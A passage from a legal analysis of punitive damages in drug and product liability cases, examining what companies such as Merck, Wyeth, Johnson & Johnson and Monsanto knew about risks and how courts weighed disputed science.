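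But Getman and Werner may have trusted the drug partly because their staff gave them false or incomplete results. A rule that counts only the beliefs of top managers favors companies where bad results never reach those managers. The California judges avoided this problem by treating Van Maanen's acts as the company's own. They also let jurors infer from the company's years of testing and its enthusiasm for the drug that senior managers had some idea of the true results. One vice president had admitted in a memo that "the full body of company knowledge" had not gone to the FDA with a later application.

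When each man started taking the drug does not explain why Roginsky lost his punitive award and Toole kept his. Toole started in July 1960 and Roginsky in February 1961, just after Merck's report, so if anything the company knew more when Roginsky began.

Friendly also worried about hundreds of juries each punishing the same conduct. Awards like Roginsky's could add up to tens of millions of dollars, while the company's criminal fines for false statements to the FDA came to $80,000. He therefore predicted that New York's courts would require clear proof, but the company in *Simpson*, the 1990 asbestos case, still faced the ordinary standard of proof. Friendly called *Roginsky* a close case, and one of the three judges dissented.

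He had a fair point about hindsight bias, which psychologists have since tested on mock jurors. He wrote that a strong case of recklessness could have been made against Columbus if he had come home with lives lost and nothing found. But MER/29's users, unlike Columbus's sailors, did not know about the danger, because they had not been told about the rats. *Toole* is the better decision on the falsified data, since Richardson-Merrell had given the FDA false results and could hardly use the agency's approval as evidence that its own confidence was reasonable.

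### Letters from doctors

Sterling Drug learned about the dangers of Aralen, its brand of chloroquine, largely from people outside the company. Its Winthrop division had sold the drug for malaria since 1946. In the 1950s doctors began prescribing it for lupus and arthritis, usually at higher doses and for much longer. Clifton Hoffman, an architectural draftsman in Pennsylvania, took it for lupus from 1957 to 1965. It damaged his retinas, and by 1971 he was legally blind.

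In *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc.* (1973), a jury awarded Hoffman $437,000 in compensation, but the trial judge refused to let it consider punitive damages. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on punitive damages. It also ordered a new trial on the amount of compensation, because an economist had assumed without enough evidence that Hoffman's pay would rise 6 percent a year for 26 years.

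The judges listed what the company had learned and what it had told doctors. In 1956 a St. Louis doctor reported that a lupus patient on Aralen was slowly losing her sight. Winthrop's medical department answered that nobody had reported permanent blindness from the drug, but that it could not assume blindness was impossible. In 1958 another doctor described a woman with a degenerating retina. In October 1959 three doctors reported in the *Lancet* on three patients with apparently irreversible damage, and concluded that chloroquine had caused it.

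Winthrop first told doctors about retinal damage in July 1960, on a product card and in a brochure. It cited the three published cases and attributed them to "idiosyncrasy", meaning that these patients were unusually sensitive. By then its files also held reports of retinal changes in about seven other patients on Aralen or a related drug, which made the cases harder to dismiss as exceptions.

A single letter of this kind proves little, since lupus patients can lose their sight for other reasons. A 1957 case report had attributed the loss to lupus. But a doctor sees only a few patients on a given drug, whereas the manufacturer receives reports from doctors all over the country. So even if the letters are weak evidence that Aralen caused blindness, they may be strong evidence that Sterling suspected it did. The Third Circuit said that the company undoubtedly knew by 1960 that a connection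 was at least possible. Jurors could find that it was certain of the connection by then, or by 1961 or 1962.

Where Sterling put the warning also counted against it. Its salesmen handed out the cards and brochures, but some doctors would not see salesmen or take their literature. The company did not mention retinal damage in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the standard handbook on prescription drugs, until 1963. In February of that year it wrote to 248,000 physicians. It could have done both much earlier, and the cost would presumably have been small compared with the risk of blinding people.

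The FDA's rules at the time helped both companies, because a company could comply with them and still know much more than the agency did. Until 1963, makers of approved drugs did not have to tell the agency about letters they received from doctors, so the Third Circuit held that Hoffman could not win damages for Sterling's failure to do so. Richardson-Merrell also had no duty to report Merck's cataract findings.

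Judge Hastie dissented on punitive damages because he thought the evidence of fault was too weak. *Hoffman* also came twelve years before *Martin*, the Pennsylvania asbestos case, but the letters doctors had sent Winthrop might well have met even *Martin*'s awareness test. The letters concerned Winthrop's own product and the kind of patients who were taking it, whereas the asbestos companies in *Martin* had access to general medical literature.

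### Hormone therapy and the studies Wyeth did not want

Donna Scroggin took estrogen and progestin for menopause symptoms from 1989 until 2000, when doctors found cancer in both her breasts. Wyeth made Premarin, an estrogen drug, and Prempro, which combined the two hormones. Upjohn made Provera, a progestin. Doctors prescribed the hormones together because progestin reduced the risk of uterine cancer from estrogen.

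The evidence about breast cancer was mixed for about 25 years. In 1976 a government scientist, Dr. Robert Hoover, told Wyeth that women who had used estrogen for at least 15 years had twice the usual risk. Wyeth's own doctors had concluded the month before that estrogen did not appear to raise the risk. Participants at FDA meetings in 1990 and 1991 found the evidence inconclusive, and until 1995 the prevailing view was that progestin might even protect the breast. A large trial answered the question in 2002, when the National Institutes of Health stopped it three years early. Women on the combined hormones were 24 percent more likely to develop breast cancer than women on a placebo. In a later analysis of only the women who kept taking their pills, the risk was about three and a half times as high.

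Wyeth had also told users about the disagreement. Its Prempro leaflet said that some studies had found up to twice the usual rate of breast cancer in long-term estrogen users, that most had found no increase, and that the effect of added progestin was unknown. Wyeth therefore had an unusually strong claim that the science was unsettled and that both its customers and its regulator knew it.

A jury nonetheless awarded Scroggin $2.7 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $19.36 million against Wyeth and $7.76 million against Upjohn. The trial judge struck out both punitive awards (*In re Prempro Products Liability Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2008). Much of the evidence had come in through Dr. Suzanne Parisian, a former FDA medical officer. The judge decided he should have excluded most of her testimony, because she had mainly read company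 documents aloud without explaining which FDA rules the companies had broken. He did not think the remaining evidence was clear and convincing.

In *In re Prempro Products Liability Litigation* (2009), the Eighth Circuit agreed about Parisian but treated the two companies differently. Upjohn had hired consultants in 1990 to review the research on breast cancer. They found the evidence inconclusive and recommended further studies. Upjohn never carried out those studies, but it let the consultants publish their findings, so other scientists could see what was still unknown. The court found too little evidence of malice and ended the punitive claim against Upjohn.

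Wyeth had done more than neglect research. When Hoover's study was about to appear, its staff wrote that they could not wait "for the axe to start its descent" before deciding how to blunt it. They considered running their own study but never did. According to a later memo, Wyeth customarily refused to supply Premarin for studies involving breast cancer. In 1995 it agreed to share mammograms with a British scientist only if it had the final say over his conclusions. Someone responding to an unfavorable study in 1996 wrote "dismiss/distract" by hand. In 2000 Wyeth hired a writing company to produce an article on why progestin might not cause breast cancer, and a medical journal published it under a doctor's name.

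The trial judge had examined the documents one at a time and found that none proved reckless indifference. The Eighth Circuit said he had missed the pattern. One attack on a study, or one failure to do research, might be innocent, but jurors could see recklessness in a company that did both for decades. Judge Friendly had accepted the same principle in *Roginsky*, though he thought the evidence in that case fell short even when taken together.

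The Eighth Circuit was right to treat the documents as a whole. A company that keeps its drug out of breast cancer studies has less right to complain later that such studies are scarce. Still, the documents show more clearly that Wyeth disliked questions about breast cancer than that it knew Prempro raised the risk. Wyeth also supported the trial that settled the matter, after the FDA had approved Prempro on condition that the company study the risk.

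The Eighth Circuit ordered a new trial on punitive damages against Wyeth, rather than restoring Scroggin's award, because Parisian's testimony might have prejudiced the jury. The ruling may be of limited use to plaintiffs in states with stricter standards, such as Maryland, because Arkansas's statute covers a company that "knew or ought to have known" that its conduct would probably cause injury, provided it also acted with malice or reckless disregard.

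### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, in 1999. The Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals' *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009) recounts what the company knew. Before approval, one researcher had suggested that the drug might promote blood clots because it suppressed a substance that prevents them but not one that encourages them. Merck told the FDA's advisers about this theory in 1998. The agency considered the risk theoretical, and 54 trials had shown no significant increase in cardiovascular problems.

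Merck received the results of a larger trial, VIGOR, in March 2000. About 4,000 patients had taken Vioxx and about 4,000 had taken naproxen, an older painkiller. Twenty patients on Vioxx had suffered clots of the kind that cause heart attacks and strokes, compared with four on naproxen. Merck attributed the 16-case difference to naproxen preventing clots rather than to Vioxx causing them.

The trial could not show who was right, because it had no placebo group. If naproxen had no effect on clots, Vioxx caused 16 of the 20 cases among its users, or 80 percent. If Vioxx had no effect, naproxen prevented 80 percent of the clots its users would otherwise have had, which would be a remarkably large benefit for an arthritis drug. Merck had some support from two studies of Alzheimer's patients, in which people on Vioxx had fewer clots than people on a placebo. But the Vioxx users in those studies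 took 25 milligrams a day, half the dose in VIGOR.

Merck's theory about naproxen was reasonable to investigate in March 2000, but the company presented it as the explanation in a press release that month. The FDA later warned Merck that its promotional campaign minimized the VIGOR findings and that no adequate studies supported its claim about naproxen. In a training video, Merck told its sales representatives to answer "That is not true" if a doctor asked whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, though by then the company could honestly have said at most that it did not think so.

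Jurors in the *Ernst* trial also saw correspondence about Merck's response to critics of Vioxx. A stock analyst had written that arthritis patients on Vioxx had more cardiovascular problems than those on a placebo, and that he doubted the naproxen theory. Merck's chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, forwarded the message to a colleague and wrote that if the analyst said this at a meeting, "I will boil him in oil". A Stanford professor complained that a Merck doctor had threatened consequences for him and the university if a colleague kept criticizing Vioxx in lectures.

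These messages prove that people at Merck tried to silence critics, but they are weaker evidence of what those people believed about the drug. Scolnick may have been angry because he thought the analyst was wrong. The threats are more damaging because they could distort expert opinion, as the tobacco companies' campaign did.

Three early verdicts against Merck included punitive damages, and all three ran into trouble on appeal.

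| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ernst* (Texas) | $24.45 million | $229 million | Everything reversed |
| *Garza* (Texas) | $7 million | $25 million | Everything reversed in May 2008 |
| *McDarby* (New Jersey) | $4.5 million | $9 million | Compensation upheld, punitive award vacated |

Texas caps had already cut the *Ernst* judgment to $26.1 million and, according to JURIST's *Texas appeals court overturns jury award against Merck in Vioxx case* (2008), the *Garza* judgment to $7.75 million. Bob Ernst had died after taking Vioxx for eight months. The appeals court ruled for Merck because nobody had proved that a clot killed him, so it did not need to decide whether Merck had acted with malice. In *Garza*, the family had not ruled out the dead man's existing heart disease as the cause of his clots, according to SCOTXblog's *Texas Court Overturns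 Vioxx Ruling*. The New Jersey court vacated McDarby's punitive award on a ground concerning the state's product liability statute, as the Associated Press reported in *Widow's $26M Vioxx verdict scrapped* (2008).

These decisions therefore do not settle whether the naproxen theory was an honest belief or an excuse. The jury verdicts do not settle it either. They stood at 12 for Merck and five for plaintiffs by May 2008, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx verdict tossed* (2008), but a jury could find for Merck because it doubted that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack.

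The evidence became much clearer in September 2004, when a separate trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps found more cardiovascular problems among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo. The theory that naproxen protected the heart could not explain this result, because the comparison group had taken a placebo instead. Merck withdrew Vioxx a week later. A placebo trial designed to test the heart risk would have been expensive and slow, but Merck could have afforded one, since it had sold $2.5 billion worth of the drug in 2002 and had spent more than $300 million in one year on marketing it.

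### Silicone implants: punished for a danger that later studies did not find

Silicone breast implants reached patients with much less government review. The FDA gained authority over implants only in 1976 and did not classify them until 1988, according to *Health Law* (2010), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal. By then one plaintiff, Maria Stern, had won $211,000 in compensation and $1.5 million in punitive damages from the manufacturer, Dow Corning. She said her implants had caused autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body.

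Mariann Hopkins received Dow Corning implants in 1976 and 1977 and learned in 1979 that she had mixed connective tissue disease, an incurable condition that causes fatigue, weakness and pain. In 1986 a surgeon found that the implants had ruptured, replaced them and removed the leaked gel. In 1991 a jury awarded her $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld both awards in *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp* (1994), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

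Dow Corning's records were damaging. The company gave a task force less than five months to get the new implant to market, and its longest safety study lasted 80 days. One task force member warned that gel might leak through the envelope, but the company ignored design changes that would have reduced the leakage. It told salesmen to wash their samples in the nearest restroom because the implants turned oily with handling. An employee proposed dipping the envelope several times to prevent ruptures, but the company used a single dip to save money and trouble.

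Dow Corning also had the results of a study of four dogs with similar implants. The implants seemed to work properly after six months, but after two years there was inflammation that indicated an immune reaction. The company waited several years to release the results, then left out the bad ones and implied the implants were safe.

Researchers had not yet established whether implants made women ill. The first study comparing women with and without implants appeared in 1994, according to EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases*, and found no increase in immune disease. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the research and found no link between implants and illness affecting the whole body. By then Dow Corning had entered bankruptcy, and plaintiffs had agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement in 1998. Juries rarely awarded punitive damages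 in implant cases after that year, though they still held manufacturers liable for concealment and failure to warn.

One view is that the *Hopkins* award was wrong because a court should punish a company only for harming the plaintiff. On that view, if the implants did not cause Hopkins's disease, she should have received neither compensation for it nor punitive damages that rested on that compensation. The New York courts applied the same logic in *Rose*, the cigarette case. In a 2001 opinion about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Ninth Circuit said it had upheld the *Hopkins* award because Dow Corning had exposed thousands of women to painful and debilitating disease. If the implants did not cause such disease, that reason fails. Mistaken awards can also drive useful products off the market.

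The opposite answer is that punishment should depend on what the company knew when it acted. Dow Corning had seen signs of an immune reaction in dogs, had hidden them, and had done no long-term research to find out what they meant for women. It could not have known that later studies would be reassuring. A company that hides a warning sign takes the same risk whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If courts excuse companies when it doesn't, they give others a reason to hide evidence.

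The second argument is right about blame, but it does not justify paying Hopkins for a disease that the implants did not cause. A drunk driver who gets home safely has behaved as badly as one who hits somebody, yet nobody can sue him for damages. Regulators and prosecutors can punish dangerous conduct that injures nobody, but a private plaintiff needs an injury. Hopkins's implants ruptured and she needed surgery, an injury that the later research does not call into question. The jury also found that Dow Corning had committed fraud.

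A smaller punitive award would therefore have been defensible. The jury's $6.5 million was nearly eight times the compensation it awarded. If jurors had valued the ruptures and the surgery at $100,000, the same ratio would have produced punitive damages of about $774,000. The 1991 jury had no reason to separate the ruptures from the disease, because it believed that the implants had caused both. When jurors must decide before the science is settled, as in *Echeverria* and the trials over the weedkiller glyphosate, judges could ask them to value the disputed and undisputed injuries separately. If later research then showed that the product had not caused the disputed harm, courts could at least tell how much of the punitive award had depended on it.

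## What happens when scientists still disagree at the time of trial?

By the time most asbestos and tobacco cases reached a jury, scientists agreed that the products caused disease, and the lawyers were arguing about what the company had known decades earlier. But in the talcum powder and weedkiller trials, jurors heard qualified experts disagree about whether the product caused cancer, and then had to decide whether to punish the company for ignoring the danger.

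Defendants in this position argue that if competent scientists who have seen the evidence still disagree, a company that sides with the doubters has not disregarded a known danger, because nobody yet knows that there is one. Johnson & Johnson won with this argument in California and lost with it in Missouri. Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, lost three cases even though regulators had largely taken its side.

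### The $417 million talc verdict

Eva Echeverria started using Johnson's Baby Powder in 1965, when she was 11, and used it two or three times a day until 2016. In 2007 she learned that she had ovarian cancer. In 2017 a Los Angeles jury ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay her $68 million in compensation and $340 million in punitive damages. It also ordered a subsidiary, Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc., to pay $2 million in compensation and $7 million in punitive damages.

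Most of that money was struck down for a reason that had little to do with scientific disagreement. The parent company owed almost 98 percent of the total, but it had stopped making the powder in 1967, and the first study to look for a link between talc and ovarian cancer appeared in 1982. The California Court of Appeal held that the parent was not liable at all. The argument about unsettled science therefore decided only the subsidiary's $7 million, so *Echeverria* is a smaller victory for that argument than it appears from the total.

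The jury had seen company files going back to the 1960s. In a 1964 memo, a Johnson & Johnson scientist named W.H. Ashton noted that a cornstarch product had replaced talc as a condom lubricant because it was safely absorbed in the vagina "whereas, of course, talc was not". A 1975 letter on company letterhead had the subject line "Talc in the Ovaries". In 1995 a manager set out three strategies for dealing with bad publicity, ranging from doing nothing to a "pro-active" campaign. In emails from 2005 and 2006, employees discussed a project to "defend talc" and hoped that certain "helpful" scientists would take part in official reviews.

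In a 1997 letter, an outside consultant told the subsidiary that its trade association was wrong to deny any real association between talc and ovarian cancer, because at least nine published studies had found one. He warned that the public might come to see the talc industry as it saw the cigarette industry, as "denying the obvious in the face of all evidence to the contrary". That warning is terrible for the company when quoted alone, but he also called this view a potential "misperception", because the industry had good arguments that the studies were inconsistent and inconclusive. He was advising the company to replace a false argument with one he apparently believed.

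In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, rated genital use of talc "possibly carcinogenic to humans", or group 2B. The rating meant its scientists found a causal link credible but could not rule out chance, bias or some other difference between women who used talc and women who did not. Dr. Jack Siemiatycki, who chaired the IARC group, later testified for Echeverria that talc did cause ovarian cancer. He conceded that in 2006 he had not thought the evidence sufficient. A study published in 2013, six years after Echeverria's diagnosis, had done much to change his mind.

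### Enough for negligence, too little for malice

The court held that the evidence could support a finding of negligence. By 2007 several studies had found a statistical association, others had found that talc could travel to the ovaries, and the subsidiary knew about both. Its talc supplier began mentioning the IARC rating on safety sheets in 2006. Jurors could conclude that a reasonable manufacturer would have warned its customers before scientists were sure.

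Echeverria also had to prove that talc had caused her own cancer, which can be hard even if talc is dangerous. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women who never use talc develop the disease, and that talc multiplies the risk by 1.7. Then 17 in every 1,000 users will develop it, and talc will have caused seven of those 17 cases, or 41 percent. On those figures alone, a user with cancer could not show that talc more likely than not caused it. If talc tripled the risk, it would cause 20 of every 30 cases among users, and she would succeed.

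Dr. Annie Yessaian, who had treated Echeverria, relied on two studies with a figure of 1.7 for Echeverria's type of cancer, and on two others with figures above three and four that did not separate the types. She also relied on the talc particles in Echeverria's tissues and Echeverria's decades of heavy use. The appeal court thought a jury could accept this evidence. But it upheld the trial judge's order for a new trial, because the experts seriously disagreed and a trial judge may weigh the evidence herself when deciding whether to order one. The $417 million verdict did not stand, and only the compensation claim against the subsidiary could be tried again.

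The court ruled against Echeverria on punitive damages mainly because experts had never agreed that talc caused ovarian cancer. The FDA had refused to require a warning in 2014. The National Cancer Institute listed genital talc use as a risk factor in 2014 and 2015, but in 2017 it said that the weight of the evidence did not support an association. Before the lawsuit, Yessaian herself had not told her patients to avoid talc.

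The subsidiary also knew nothing about the risk that outside scientists didn't know, and IARC and the FDA shared many of its criticisms of the studies. In *Boeken*, by contrast, Philip Morris's scientists privately accepted what the company publicly denied. Finally, there was no evidence that the campaign to "defend talc" had changed IARC's rating.

Part of this reasoning is hard to defend. The legal test was whether the company was aware of *probable* danger, yet the court stressed that nobody had direct, *conclusive* evidence. A manager who privately thought talc 70 percent likely to cause cancer would have been aware of a probable danger even without conclusive proof. The better explanation for the result is that no document in the case showed that anyone at the subsidiary thought talc probably caused cancer. The 1997 consultant did not express that view either.

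The public availability of the studies shows only that the company was not hiding data. People buying baby powder do not read epidemiology journals, and a company can disregard the safety of customers who lack access to the findings even when every specialist in the field has it.

The result depended mostly on the probable-danger test. On the invented figures, managers who saw a 30 percent chance that talc really multiplied the risk by 1.7 would have estimated each user's added risk at 0.3 × 7 in 1,000, or about 1 in 480. That is a large risk to take with a cosmetic when a warning costs almost nothing, but in California it fails the test for the same reason as the risk from the hypothetical disputed drug.

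### What the court borrowed from a motorcycle case

The California judges cited the Fifth Circuit's *Satcher v. Honda Motor Company* (1995) to support their decision. James Satcher lost a leg when his Honda motorcycle collided with a car. He argued that the motorcycle should have had leg guards, and a federal jury in Mississippi awarded him about $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the compensation but threw out the punitive damages.

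Two engineers who had received federal money to test leg guards testified that strong guards would have saved the plaintiff's leg. Honda's experts replied that guards could throw a rider off the motorcycle upside down or break his neck. In Honda's own crash tests in the 1960s, guards protected the leg in some angled collisions, but other parts of the body seemed to take a harder blow when a motorcycle was hit from the side. Honda's researchers called the tests a "mere fragment" of the work still needed.

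The Fifth Circuit relied on six facts:

- Scientists genuinely disagreed about whether leg guards did more harm than good.
- No government had ever required them.
- No independent testing or professional body had recommended them.
- A physician who had done some of the original research disagreed with Satcher's engineers.
- The whole industry rejected them.
- Honda's own tests had been inconclusive.

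The judges held that, on that record, no reasonable jury could find the malice or ruthless disregard that Mississippi law required. The industry's unanimity proves little, since cigarette companies were also unanimous, and one of Satcher's engineers blamed pressure from manufacturers for the government's failure to act. The inconclusive tests are stronger evidence because they show what Honda itself had learned.

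*Satcher* fits the talc case less well than the California court implied. The experts in *Satcher* disagreed about a safety device that might itself have killed people, so a manager who cared only about riders' safety could reasonably have left it off. A warning on baby powder carried no comparable danger. If talc was harmless, the warning would have cost the company sales and sent some customers to cornstarch. Doubt about whether a product is dangerous is often a reason to warn people.

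### The same powder with asbestos in it

A year after *Echeverria*, Johnson & Johnson made the genuine-dispute argument again before the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Robert Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020). Twenty-two women with ovarian cancer, or their families, had won $550 million in compensation and $4.14 billion in punitive damages in St. Louis. The company argued on appeal that an "overwhelming scientific consensus" contradicted the claim that its talc caused ovarian cancer.

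The women's lawyers had avoided much of that dispute by arguing instead that the talc contained asbestos, and that asbestos causes ovarian cancer. One of their experts testified that IARC, the American Cancer Society and several federal agencies agreed with the second claim. The main disagreement was now about whether the talc contained asbestos, which Johnson & Johnson could test for itself. One expert had tested 36 bottles of the baby powder and found asbestos in 20. The company cited regulators and laboratories that had found none.

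Internal papers showed that the company had reason to suspect asbestos for decades. In a 1969 memo, staff acknowledged that the products contained tremolite, a mineral that can take the form of asbestos, and a company scientist advised using such talc as little as possible until there was evidence it was safe. In 1972 a consultant to the FDA reported asbestos in samples of the powder, and a laboratory the company then hired confirmed that the samples contained tremolite. In 1973 someone wrote that the company could no longer rely on the claim that its mine was clean.

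The company's choice of test was even more damaging. Under its preferred method, a laboratory first scanned the talc with X-rays and examined it under a microscope only if the scan detected something, so the test could miss small amounts of asbestos. A more sensitive method used a heavy liquid and a centrifuge to make asbestos sink while talc floated. The company had tried this method in the early 1970s and found tremolite. Staff then rejected it because they worried it would "be too sensitive", and urged the FDA to adopt the X-ray method. "We deliberately have not included a concentration technique," one of them wrote, because it would not be in the company's interests.

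Johnson & Johnson's choice of test was close to willful blindness. The company later said that its routine tests had found no asbestos, but it had chosen those tests partly because they were less likely to find any. It answered that no public health agency had ever adopted the more sensitive method, but this answer is weaker because the company had lobbied the FDA against that method.

The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the punitive damages, which also required clear and convincing evidence. It distinguished *Echeverria* because jurors in that case had seen no proof of asbestos in the powder or of an effort to keep the industry's tests insensitive. But the court went too far when it wrote that jurors could infer that the company knew its talc *caused ovarian cancer*. The documents mostly show that the company knew about traces of asbestos and regarded them as a potential hazard. In 1998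 a mineralogist told the company that the amounts of asbestos in its Vermont talc were well below the federal workplace limit. An honest manager could have believed such small amounts were harmless, as some asbestos companies had believed of low doses in earlier decades.

Missouri's law made this gap less important. To win punitive damages on a strict liability claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant actually knew of the product's *defect*. Asbestos in baby powder is plainly a defect, whatever the odds that it gives a particular user cancer. On the negligence claim, the women had to prove that the company knew, or had reason to know, that injury was highly probable, and the evidence for that was weaker. A rule based on knowledge of a defect can therefore hurt a company when it can measure the defect.

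The appeal court reduced the punitive damages to about $1.62 billion, but only because Missouri's courts lacked jurisdiction over some of the out-of-state claims. The Supreme Court of Missouri declined to hear a further appeal in a one-page order, *Robert Ingham, et al. vs. Johnson & Johnson, et al* (2020). The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to take the case, according to CertPool's *Johnson & Johnson, et al. v. Gail L. Ingham, et al*.

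Most of the internal papers about asbestos were already decades old in 2017, when the Los Angeles jury heard Echeverria's case. Johnson & Johnson's state of mind was the same in both lawsuits, but the lawyers presented different evidence.

### Roundup and the regulators

Monsanto had more official support than Johnson & Johnson did. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed it to sell glyphosate-based weedkillers since 1974. In 1991 the agency classified glyphosate as having "evidence of non-carcinogenicity for humans". In 2016 its pesticide office reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer at relevant doses. Regulators in other countries mostly agreed.

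The main exception was IARC, which in 2015 rated glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans", one step above its rating for talc. The bodies disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Monsanto stressed that IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not whether people's actual exposure is dangerous. The plaintiffs answered that IARC had used studies of real-world exposure.

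Alberta and Alva Pilliod began spraying Roundup around their California properties in 1982, and at home they often used about a gallon a week for nine months of the year. Alberta had seen television commercials in which people wearing shorts sprayed it, and she told her husband it was like sugar water. Both developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. In 2019 a jury awarded them about $55 million in compensation and $1 billion each in punitive damages.

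In *Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021), Monsanto argued to the California Court of Appeal that no evidence justified any punitive damages. Relying on *Echeverria*, it said it had acted in good faith and in line with a worldwide scientific and regulatory consensus. The majority rejected the argument because jurors could find that Monsanto had interfered with the science behind that consensus.

### Avoided tests and ghostwritten articles

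The evidence began with the original safety tests. Monsanto had won approval for glyphosate partly on the basis of animal cancer studies by an outside laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test. In 1976 investigators discovered fraud at the laboratory, and the studies turned out to be invalid. Monsanto eventually repeated them, but when the Pilliods started spraying Roundup in the early 1980s, the company was still selling it without telling customers about the problem.

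The first valid mouse study, in 1983, found rare kidney tumors in mice that had received glyphosate. When the EPA proposed to classify the chemical as a possible human carcinogen, Monsanto hired a pathologist to persuade the agency that glyphosate had not caused the tumors. He reported finding a tumor in an untreated mouse, which would have made the others look more like chance, but the EPA disagreed. The agency then asked for a new study and helped design one more likely to detect an effect, but Monsanto never carried it out.

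In the late 1990s, after four published studies had found that glyphosate or Roundup could damage DNA, Monsanto asked an expert, Dr. James Parry, to review the research. Parry thought glyphosate could cause such damage and recommended more tests. William Heydens, who led the company's product safety strategy, wrote to colleagues that they wanted someone "who can be influential with regulators", and Parry was not yet that person. "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests," he added. Monsanto did do some of those studies. It also presented evidence that Parry had later changed his mind, though nobody had a written statement from him.

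Jurors also saw evidence of ghostwriting, in which Monsanto's scientists wrote parts of articles and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names". The company answered that the articles had acknowledged its help or that its contribution had been too small to deserve authorship, and that nobody had shown the articles to be wrong or to have swayed a regulator. But even an accurate ghostwritten article does harm if it makes the evidence look more independent than it is. A regulator or doctor who reads five favorable articles by independent scientists has more reason for confidence than one who knows that the manufacturer helped write several of them.

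Another weakness in Monsanto's appeal to the regulators was that they had mainly assessed glyphosate, not Roundup. Roundup also contained a surfactant, a soap-like ingredient that helps the weedkiller penetrate a plant's waxy surface and can help it pass through human skin. Monsanto admitted that it had never run a long-term animal cancer study on any glyphosate product it sold in the United States. In 2003 one of its toxicologists, Donna Farmer, told colleagues that for this reason they could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, although they could say that about glyphosate. An agency's opinion about an ingredient is useful evidence about the product, but Farmer evidently understood that it was not conclusive.

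The EPA's position was also less firm than Monsanto suggested. In its 2016 review, the agency said the human studies were too inconsistent to determine whether glyphosate was associated with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the disease the Pilliods had. The following year, a panel of outside scientists told the agency it had departed from its own guidelines, and some of them thought there was suggestive evidence of a cancer risk.

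### Did Monsanto know that Roundup was dangerous?

The appeals court gave three reasons for treating Monsanto differently from the talc company. Monsanto had kept selling its product after learning that important safety studies were invalid, it had tried to distort scientific inquiry, and IARC had given glyphosate a more serious rating than talc. The court noted that IARC calls only about 8 percent of the substances it reviews "probably" carcinogenic, compared with 31 percent for "possibly".

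The last reason is the weakest. IARC published its rating in 2015, and the Pilliods did most of their spraying between 1982 and 2011, so the rating cannot show what Monsanto believed during those years. The court answered that some of the underlying data had been available since 1980. But the judges in *Echeverria* refused to use later research to prove what the talc company believed before the plaintiff fell ill, and that seems the better approach.

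The court's reasoning about the distortion of science was stronger, although here too the two decisions do not quite agree. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary had also tried to influence scientific reviewers, and the judges in *Echeverria* excused it partly because there was no sign it had succeeded. The *Pilliod* majority thought Monsanto's attempt could support punitive damages even without proof that any regulator had been misled. If the question is the company's state of mind, *Pilliod* is right, because a failed attempt to mislead people is as much evidence of intent as a successful one.

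The evidence less clearly proves that Monsanto knew of a probable danger. Justice Richman, who agreed that some punishment was justified but thought the amount far too large, wrote that there was "no evidence that Monsanto believed, let alone knew" that Roundup or glyphosate caused cancer. He noted that the Pilliods' own expert, Dr. Christopher Portier, had not believed it before 2015. By the trial, Portier was 90 to 95 percent sure and wanted one or two more good studies in humans. If Portier was unconvinced until 2015, a jury would need some particular reason to think Monsanto was convinced in 1990.

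The majority did not identify one. It found the evidence sufficient because jurors could infer a conscious disregard for safety from Monsanto's indifference to warning signs and its efforts to manage the research. It did not apply the "probable dangerous consequences" test that had decided *Echeverria*. The majority's approach comes close to punishing Monsanto for not wanting to know. There is a good case for such a rule, but it differs from the *Echeverria* test.

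### What the companies finally owed

The Pilliods were the third set of plaintiffs to keep a punitive award against Monsanto, after Johnson in a California state court and Hardeman in federal court. Monsanto acknowledged that Johnson's award and the Pilliods' punished the same conduct. The California Court of Appeal recorded the sums in all three cases in its *Pilliod* opinion.

| Case | Jury's punitive award | Final punitive award |
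|---|---|---|
| *Satcher* (leg guards) | $2 million | Nothing |
| *Echeverria* (talc) | $347 million | Nothing |
| *Ingham* (asbestos in talc) | $4.14 billion | $1.62 billion |
| *Johnson* (Roundup) | $250 million | Just over $10 million |
| *Hardeman* (Roundup) | $75 million | $20 million |
| *Pilliod* (Roundup) | $2 billion | $69.4 million |

Judges cut the Roundup awards by 73 to 97 percent, mainly because the U.S. Constitution limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, not because the experts disagreed. The final ratio was one to one in *Johnson*, a little under four to one in *Hardeman* and four to one in *Pilliod*. Richman would have given more weight to the other side of the scientific argument when setting the amount. Setting the amount is a sensible stage at which to consider that disagreement, because a company that might have been right about its product seems less blameworthy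 than one that knew it was wrong, even if both behaved badly.

Monsanto later moved away from the argument about its state of mind. In *Dennis v. Monsanto* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), another Roundup appeal, it argued only that courts were punishing it repeatedly for the same conduct and that federal law barred the claim that it should have warned users about cancer. The California court rejected the federal law argument in November 2025, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted it seven months later.

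### The Supreme Court takes warnings away from juries

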